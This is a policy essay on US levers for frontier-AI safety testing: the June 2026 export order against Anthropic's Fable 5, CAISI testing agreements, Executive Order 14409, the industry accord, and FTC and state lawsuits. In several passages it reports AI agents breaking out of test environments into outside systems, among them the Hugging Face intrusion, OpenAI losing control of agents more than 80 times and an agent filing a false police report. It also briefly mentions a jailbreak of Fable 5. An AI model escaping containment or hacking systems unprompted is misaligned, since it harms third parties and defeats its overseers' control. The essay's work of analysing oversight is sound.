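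The hazard named in the order was use by foreign military intelligence. This overlaps with catastrophic risk, because a hostile state could use a model that is good at hacking to attack a power grid. But the order did not address an American extortionist who caused a catastrophe by using Fable 5 to shut down every hospital in Ohio. It did cover a Russian analyst who used the model to translate stolen emails, even though that would cause no catastrophe.

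On the second test, the order came three days after release. That was mostly bad timing, since the regulations don't prevent Commerce from sending an is-informed letter before a model goes on sale. Commerce would need to know enough about the model by then, though, and in June it had already tested Fable 5 and apparently been satisfied.

The order restricted access to models but not training, so Anthropic could have used those eighteen days to train a more capable successor. The order did affect internal deployment, but it restricted employees by nationality, regardless of what they were doing. An American employee could keep using Mythos 5 for anything, while a British colleague could not use it even to repair the safeguards that had caused the trouble. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers the government needed, and Commerce took two weeks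 to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff.

Whether the order would have survived in court is unknown. Its weakest point was treating remote access as an export. The major questions doctrine might also have counted against the government, because no earlier administration had claimed this power over a commercial AI model. In the order's favour, Commerce routinely restricts technology for national security reasons, and the order applied to two products rather than a whole industry.

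The order also did not require any test. Lutnick set no score for Fable 5 to reach and did not ask anyone to measure what it could do. Testing was only part of the process of lifting the restrictions, when CAISI examined the new safeguards. Lutnick announced in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

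### Two readings of the episode

On one reading, the June 2026 order proves that a non-legislative lever can reach catastrophic cyber risk. Officials believed that a model could help people carry out serious attacks. They sent a letter, without any new law from Congress, and within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use the model, in the United States or anywhere else. It came back with a stronger safeguard and a promise about future models. If Sacks is right that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, they were worried about the model itself, and the rule on foreign nationals was just the legal means they had.

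On the other reading, the order restricted only foreign access, and Americans lost the model as an unintended side effect. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable 5 running for every American customer, still vulnerable to the jailbreak. The June order gives every developer a reason to build such a check before the next one. A company that does so will be able to keep selling a dangerous model to Americans during an export ban.

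The second reading is right about the law. The officials may have wanted the model withdrawn from everyone, but they had no power to order that. A lever that depends on a company keeping poor records is not a reliable defence against catastrophe.

However, a company that can check nationality would still be under more pressure than the second reading implies. A developer that can serve only Americans loses its foreign revenue and has to bar some of its own engineers from their work. It would still want to settle, and the government could ask for better safeguards and early access to the next model in return. The terms Anthropic agreed to are therefore better evidence for the first reading than the shutdown is. They show that Commerce can use its control over foreign access to bargain for testing that it has no clear power to order.

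Taking Fable 5 offline probably did not make anyone much safer. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, a criminal who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same work with another model that evening. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this outcome, and officials may have known of something worse than the report describes. But the test is easy to repeat, and the government has not published anything that contradicts it.

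The order also harmed safety somewhat. According to The Next Web, it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute from the two models while the institute was evaluating them. For two weeks, it also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

### Why published weights escape

The models Anthropic tested against Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Lutnick could not have switched off Kimi K2.7 or an American model whose developer had published the weights.

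The first obstacle is the exemption for published software. Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the export regulations, so an is-informed letter probably doesn't apply to weights once they are freely available. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic itself might have used this exemption because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic had let people use the model but had not released its weights.

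Repealing the exemption would not help much. The June order worked because one company controlled every copy of Fable 5 that the public could use. Once a model is published, thousands of people may have copies on their own machines, and the developer has no more power over those copies than anyone else. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

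The obvious time for Commerce to intervene is before publication, when it could tell an American developer that it needs a licence to put the weights online because foreigners would be able to download them. The government would not have to argue that remote use is an export, because a person who downloads the weights receives the item. But the First Amendment objection to prior restraints would be at its strongest, and Commerce would have to act before the upload, because a letter sent afterwards would be useless. Commerce usually would not have this option for a model that a foreign company trains and publishes abroad.

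The lever is therefore strongest against hosted models, whose developers can already switch them off and repair their safeguards. Isaac Harris, who runs an AI and national security nonprofit, told Reuters after the order ended that there was still "a question mark" over equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. The four House members had asked Lutnick on June 18 whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, could already do what worried him about Fable 5.

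## Testing that companies accept under the threat of an order

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can't make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was in neither group.

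### What CAISI tests

The agreements let CAISI examine a model before and after its public release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced the May agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some on models that were still unreleased. The tests cover hacking, biology and chemistry, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts*.

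Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. Testing this version shows what a criminal could get from the model if someone later found a way past the safeguards, whereas testing the finished product mostly shows whether the testers could get past them at the time. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing, so a tester who knows secret details of a weapons programme can judge whether the model's answers would really help someone.

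The company decides what to do after a bad test result. NIST describes the agreements as a way of sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release. If CAISI found that a model stripped of its safeguards could plan an attack on a city's water supply, the company could strengthen its filters, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

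A company that went ahead would take a risk, because another part of the Commerce Department writes export-control letters. But this threat may also make the tests worse, because a developer that expects an honest test to lead to an order has less reason to hand over the version without safeguards. NIST's word "frequently" suggests that handing it over is optional. A good result doesn't fully protect a company either, since officials had tested Fable 5 before Commerce restricted it on June 12.

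### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks objected, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

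The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
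3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Each step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress calls the June 12 action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of this clause. The action certainly contradicts the spirit of the clause, but probably not its wording, which says only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing. A later section preserves the powers departments already have by law, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt coerced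 could not sue for breach of the clause.

The order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if they find something alarming and the developer disagrees. The Brennan Center concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, knowing that it might face legal and financial backlash. The Center also doubts that the agencies have enough staff for the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost a third of its employees under this administration.

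### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told the government who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post and wrote that the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the model "the green light" for a broad launch.

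This was de facto licensing, since OpenAI waited twelve days for an approval that no law required. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw it as the answer to whether the government was singling Anthropic out. It does show that officials were interested in more than Anthropic, but they treated the two companies differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after its launch, although officials say they had first asked Anthropic to act.

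A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The administration invited AI companies to discuss it the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests are cybersecurity assessments of how well a model can attack.

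The public has learned little else about the framework. On September 9, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). He had not done so by mid-October, and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress was still asking which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Conner also asked whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It has since withdrawn that request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarised by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

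It isn't clear whether any company had complied, but the request shows that informal pressure can reduce testing as well as increase it. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale, so American officials were asking companies to give up a check that at least one of them had been using. To forbid such testing by regulation, an agency would normally have to publish a proposal and explain it. The public learned of this policy mainly from a newspaper report that it had ended.

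### The accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control over frontier models that the accord calls for. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the whole process.

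The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It soon announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord's commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those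 controls and should aim to hold the first board review. These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

CAISI seems to have weakened over the same months. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October it was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press found that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its staff had also been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

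As of early December, the United States has voluntary government tests with an unpublished standard and voluntary company audits, most of which have not begun.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

Critics of the arrangement come from several camps and have different objections. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, objects mainly to the lack of rules. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the June order really set up involuntary licensing and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, similarly called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes, and blamed officials for not hiring the necessary experts.

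Both complaints date from June, before the framework existed. The framework finished in August may have resolved them by specifying what companies have to do, but only a small group can check whether it did. The critics' case is therefore weaker than it was in June, but it has not been refuted.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, accepts that the government may need to license truly dangerous models. But it objects that officials acted against Fable 5 after release, because of one jailbreak report, with no formal tests or agreed threshold. It calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Even before Commerce acted against Anthropic, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the June order's method relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the usual process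 of making rules and being held accountable for them.

The Center for American Progress worries most about political abuse. It imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" before an election while refusing the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding up one company's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But an official could say the details were classified whether the reason for holding back a model was good or bad. The Center also points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce restricted the company's models.

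Defenders of the arrangement reply that it gets models tested now. Congress has passed none of the bills that would require testing. But CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May, and the June order produced a framework within two months. BGR calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The vice president has defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

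The testing record is a good argument for CAISI's agreements but a weaker one for the threat of an order, because CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations before Commerce restricted anyone's model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, used that record to argue that the government doesn't need coercive power. It feared that officials with such power would block models to extract political concessions, such as changes to answers they disliked. The case for the threat rests on what it added, mainly the GPT-5.6 delay and Anthropic's promise of early access to future models. These are gains if the models are dangerous, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones.

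The critics are right that this is licensing in practice, at least for GPT-5.6. Their argument for rejecting it on that basis alone is weaker, since several of them would accept licensing under a statute. The secrecy is the more serious problem, because it prevents anyone from checking whether the other objections are justified.

### Hazards other than hacking

Executive Order 14409 classifies models only by their hacking ability. If the Californian company's new model, which gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen, is mediocre at hacking, it would not be a covered frontier model, so the framework would not prompt the government to request it. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, it could still submit the model there for testing, which covers biological risk.

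The main arrangements cover different hazards:

| Arrangement | Hazards | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | CAISI and other agencies | The company decides whether to change the model |
| Framework under the June order | Hacking | Agencies including the NSA | Unpublished. The order gives no power to stop a release |
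| September accord | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment, models breaking into systems unprompted | The company and an auditor it hires | The company's board sees that someone fixes the problem |

Loss of control appears only in the accord, where the companies check themselves. A benchmark of hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a computer when told to, not whether it will do so without being told. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face in July, the same month officials cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Mascellino, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

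A model that escapes is more dangerous if it is good at hacking, so a cyber test is somewhat relevant to loss of control. But all these incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and a review before release may come too late to prevent such accidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI responded to the incidents by calling for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into what companies do with models internally. The October statement that companies "must" report incidents sounds like a step towards mandatory reporting, although the task force has not named a law that would let it punish a company for failing to report.

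The accord lists the widest range of hazards but has the least outside scrutiny. Each company will choose its own auditor, write its own minimum standards, and report to its own board. An auditor could still find serious problems, and it may see much more of the company than a government tester would. But if the auditor reported that a model could help make a pathogen, the company would decide what to do, as it does under CAISI's agreements.

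### Tests with no published standard

The government has good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. If it published the tasks, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which methods officials fear most. Medical schools likewise keep next year's exam questions secret, but their students know the pass mark and what happens if they miss it.

The June order sets a threshold for which models the government would like to see, but no standard for which are safe to release. Officials could therefore clear one company's model in twelve days and ask another company to wait until spring, even if the two models were equally capable and had equally good safeguards. The second company might suspect favouritism but would have no standard to cite. The order does let agencies share assessments with developers, so companies may know more than the public does.

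There is also nobody outside the government to catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and judges models by it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests, while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

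Her plan would probably catch technical errors without revealing the tasks. It would protect less against political pressure, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which also runs the NSA. A further step would be to publish the hazards tested, the general level of ability that counts as dangerous, and the outcome for each model, none of which would help an attacker much.

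A secret test can still improve safety. If testers find that a model will write working attacks on hospital software, and the developer fixes the problem, patients are safer whether or not anybody publishes the result. But the public can't judge whether officials looked for the right dangers or acted on what they found, so a secret test is better described as a safety service to the government and the developer than as oversight of either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises similar doubts about coverage, which could be poor if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short.

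### Why companies comply

Companies had reasons to accept testing before anyone threatened them. They get free work from experts with access to classified information, and they may hope to please a large customer or avoid a damaging accident. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements almost two years before the June order.

President Biden's reporting order was in force at the time, so the two companies may not have acted freely. But both kept working with CAISI after Trump repealed the order, and Anthropic held back its Mythos model this spring before the government had restricted any model. This is fairly good evidence that some companies will accept testing, and even delay a product, for their own reasons.

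It is less clear why Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. The administration was then considering a system for reviewing new models, and the companies may have wanted to show that voluntary testing was enough, or they may just have wanted the tests.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI agreed to the officials' request on GPT-5.6 under pressure. It had planned an open launch, and its chief executive made clear that he disliked the change. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic refused a similar request before Commerce had ever used export controls on a model, and OpenAI agreed two weeks after Commerce first did so. These are only two companies with different products, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration, so OpenAI might have agreed without the threat. Still, the law firm HSF Kramer, which describes the review as voluntary on its face, warns of significant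 risk for companies that stay out and suggests that cooperating may work better than suing.

So whether companies cooperate voluntarily may depend on what the government asks for. Letting testers use a model for a few weeks is a small burden on a developer, and several have done it without much pressure. Postponing a launch is a much larger burden. The long record of cooperation on easy requests is therefore not evidence that companies would also volunteer for more demanding ones.

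A change in the threat would provide better evidence. If a court ruled that using a model remotely is not an export, Commerce would lose much of its power over hosted models. Companies that kept delaying releases at the government's request would then be doing so mostly for other reasons. It would also help to see whether competitors kept agreeing after one developer refused a request and suffered nothing for it.

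Britain's AI Security Institute has no obvious means of punishing an American developer that withholds a model, and since October the companies have been free to share models with it again. If they do so before their next major releases, and include versions without safeguards, that would suggest they value the testing itself. Compliance with the December deadlines will be less informative, because a company might hire an auditor on time for safety, for its reputation, or to avoid a repeat of what happened to Fable 5.

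## Whether consumer protection and privacy enforcement can require safety testing

In a December 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to test any future facial recognition system before using it on customers. No American statute required a pharmacy to do that. The FTC obtained the commitment under a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Rite Aid could not withdraw later, as a developer can from an agreement with CAISI. An enforcer could try the same approach to get frontier developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

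### Deception and unfairness

Under the test LawAI sets out, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, which roughly means that it could affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone got hurt, so deception is better suited than most legal claims to a disaster that has not happened.

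An unfairness claim doesn't require a false statement, but the FTC has to weigh the likely injury against the benefits. That comparison is difficult for a frontier model, because a small chance of catastrophe is hard to measure, while the benefits to millions of users are easy to show. An enforcer would probably do better to challenge a company's failure to test the model than the model itself. Skipping the tests might get the model to consumers a few weeks sooner, and even a small risk might outweigh that small benefit.

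States have similar laws, some of them broader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a court decision under which a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also immoral, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. Read literally, this test can cover sufficiently immoral conduct that injures no one. The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under a test much like the federal one, presumably in case the judge applies that test instead. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets an enforcer use it against violations of many other laws.

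The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but if the company then breaks an order, the penalty can exceed $50,000 per violation. Much of the agency's power over a company therefore begins when the company signs a consent order.

### The Rite Aid order

For about eight years, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The system often matched the wrong person, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the agency treated the lack of reasonable precautions as a violation of both the FTC Act and an earlier settlement with the company.

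The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition on customers for five years. The company also had to destroy the photos it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. After the ban, it would have to assess any new biometric security system in writing, including the system's accuracy and likely errors, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment*. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition* describes a continuing programme of testing, training and safeguards. Rite Aid could not deploy or keep using a system if it could not control the risks to consumers. Its chief executive had to certify each year that the company was following the order, the FTC announced.

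With a few words changed, these terms would make a fairly strict rule for frontier models. A developer would have to assess each new model in writing, test it, and hold it back if the tests found risks the developer could not control. The FTC Act states none of these duties, but a consent order can include them because it is partly a contract, and a company may agree to more than a court would have ordered after a trial. The FTC can also write an order somewhat broader than the original violation, to stop the company from doing something similar in another way.

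However, Rite Aid's errors had already hurt identifiable people, including the 11-year-old girl, and accuracy testing is the obvious remedy for an inaccurate system. If a developer's model has never helped anyone make a weapon, there is no comparable victim.

Rite Aid also agreed to the order while it was going through bankruptcy. A rich developer might fight instead, as LabMD, a small medical laboratory, did after the FTC accused it of failing to protect patients' data. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order against LabMD because it required "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do. A developer could make the same objection to an order to test its models "adequately". The FTC could name particular tests in response, but a new model might make them useless within a year. A consent order can avoid this problem by letting an outside assessor update the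 tests, if the developer accepts the assessor.

Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban was due to end, so its case will not show how well such a duty works.

### What the FTC is doing now

The FTC's current majority is wary of orders that restrict what an AI tool can do, as it showed when it cancelled the Rytr order. Its reasoning in that case was about tools that customers misuse, so it would not have applied to Rite Aid, which made errors when it used its system on its own customers.

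The FTC still uses the federal ban on deception to sue companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. In December 2025 the President told the agency to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

The FTC's most useful power for catastrophic risk may be the little-known Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry and demand confidential information from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies test for harm before and after release. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the inquiry as being about the chatbots' effects on children.

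The FTC could use Section 6(b) to ask similar questions about pathogens or hacking, but it has shown no sign of doing so. Section 6(b) resembles the information power in the Defense Production Act, except that it does not expire every few years and the FTC would not have to connect its questions to national defence. Neither power makes a company run more tests.

### What the states have asked for

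A bipartisan coalition of 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies on December 9, 2025, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (State attorneys general, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter linked chatbots to several deaths, including a murder-suicide and the suicides of two teenagers, and to poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis. It also described chatbots grooming children and telling them to hide conversations from their parents.

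The attorneys general asked for sixteen changes and wanted a commitment by January 16, 2026. Four of the requests concern testing or recall:

- "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before a company offers a model to the public;
- access for independent evaluators before release, with freedom to publish their findings without the company's approval;
- publication of safety test results before each rollout;
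- procedures for recalling a model if the company can't stop the dangerous outputs.

The tests that the attorneys general requested are close to what people who worry about catastrophic risk want, but they target a different hazard. The attorneys general defined a sycophantic output as one that chases the user's approval, and a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead. Accurate instructions for growing a pathogen fit neither definition, so a model could pass these tests and still be very helpful to a terrorist. An outside evaluator with access to the model before release might notice the problem anyway. The letter was only a request, although the attorneys general warned that failing to add safeguards might violate their laws.

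Florida went to court on June 1, 2026. The state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, gave unreliable professional advice, weakened users' critical thinking, and addicted children while collecting their data. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant too. Its ten claims include unfairness, deception, negligence and public nuisance. Florida wants the court to:

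- forbid the practices that violate its consumer law or create a nuisance;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notice and a parent's verified consent;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
- award damages, including punitive damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

None of these requests expressly demands a test before release, but Florida does want the court to forbid, among other practices, "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing". If Florida won everything it asked for, OpenAI would have to test ChatGPT adequately or stop offering it in the state. The judge would have to decide what "adequate" means. Judging by the rest of the complaint, the tests would probably cover suicide, violence and harm to children. The complaint also mentions the risk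 of human extinction, mainly as something Altman has admitted, to support its claim that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits.

Other states were already investigating OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported on June 13 that a coalition had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman on August 3 that the company's failure to ensure safety posed an "imminent risk". According to the Iowa Attorney General, they told OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could keep them under control.

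On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They shared lawyers and large parts of the text (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most of the harms they allege, including dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, are also in Florida's suit, but the states add complaints about agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Idaho lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children, is reviewing misaligned models, and has found nothing comparable to the July incident.

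Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages, civil penalties and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works and protect its users better. Some demands go much further and would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI could hardly show this without testing, and the restriction would apply before release. It would be close to a capability limit, which few people expected from consumer protection law.

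A court is unlikely to order safety testing of a model still in development under consumer protection law. These laws cover trade or commerce, which Florida's statute, for example, defines as advertising, offering or supplying something, and a model in development hasn't reached any consumer. The states could argue that testing is needed to prevent future deception, but the connection is weak. A judge would also have to decide whether the model is aligned, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

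A settlement is more likely than a verdict to produce a testing duty. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI could include tests before release. The states would probably insist first on tests for harm to children, because a jury would find those cases easiest to understand. If OpenAI wanted to end nine suits at once, it might also promise to test for hacking and weapons risks, which might take little extra work because it already runs some such tests, and the states would gain the power to enforce that promise.

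### Safety frameworks as promises to the public

The best argument that consumer protection law can reach catastrophic risk is that an attorney general can sue a developer for deception about its safety practices before anyone is hurt. Suppose a frontier developer writes in its published safety framework that it will not release a model that gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen until it has installed certain safeguards. If its own tests show that a model gives such help, and it releases the model without the safeguards, it has told the public something false about a catastrophic hazard.

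Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of testing into a week. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and employees were reportedly dismayed that the company treated the process as an afterthought. Florida separately accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. But the 83-page complaint is mostly about injuries to users and discusses the framework in only one paragraph.

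The clearest case so far came in mid-November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and watched them closely. Bonta alleges that the company instead "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The company has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

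Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The nuisance claim matters because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. If the court accepts that badly contained experiments endanger the public the way a leaking chemical plant does, it could order OpenAI to contain them properly. The hazard in this case is loss of control, which is a catastrophic risk in its more severe forms.

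The suit alleges that OpenAI ran tests carelessly, so an order would probably govern how the company tests rather than make it test more. It might even lead OpenAI to test less. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models, but CAISI also often tests models with safeguards removed. A developer that fears another lawsuit could build a better-sealed testing environment or run fewer hacking tests, and running fewer tests is cheaper. A court could prevent this by ordering both containment and testing.

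Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier, seeking an injunction, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite an agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who co-led the December 2025 letter when he was New Jersey's attorney general. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits may be able to show this, because California's Supreme Court has accepted staff time spent responding to a threat as such a loss for an organisation.

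None of these cases has reached judgment. An enforcer who relies on a safety framework will also have to show that it misled consumers, and few people read a long technical document before using a chatbot. The FTC usually presumes that a company's express claims are material, which helps the enforcer, but the case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise in its advertisements.

Frameworks can also be vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A judge might well find both readings reasonable, which would make it hard to call the company's statement deceptive.

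### The incentive to promise less

If a company can face legal action for breaking a promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. They might replace "We will not release a model that gives substantial help with a pathogen," which can turn out to be false, with "We consider a range of evidence about biological risk," which almost never can. The most careful developer, with the most specific framework, would then face more legal risk than a competitor that had published nothing.

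Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have added this clause for competitive reasons, and there is no evidence that it was worried about consumer law. But the clause would make a deception case harder to win.

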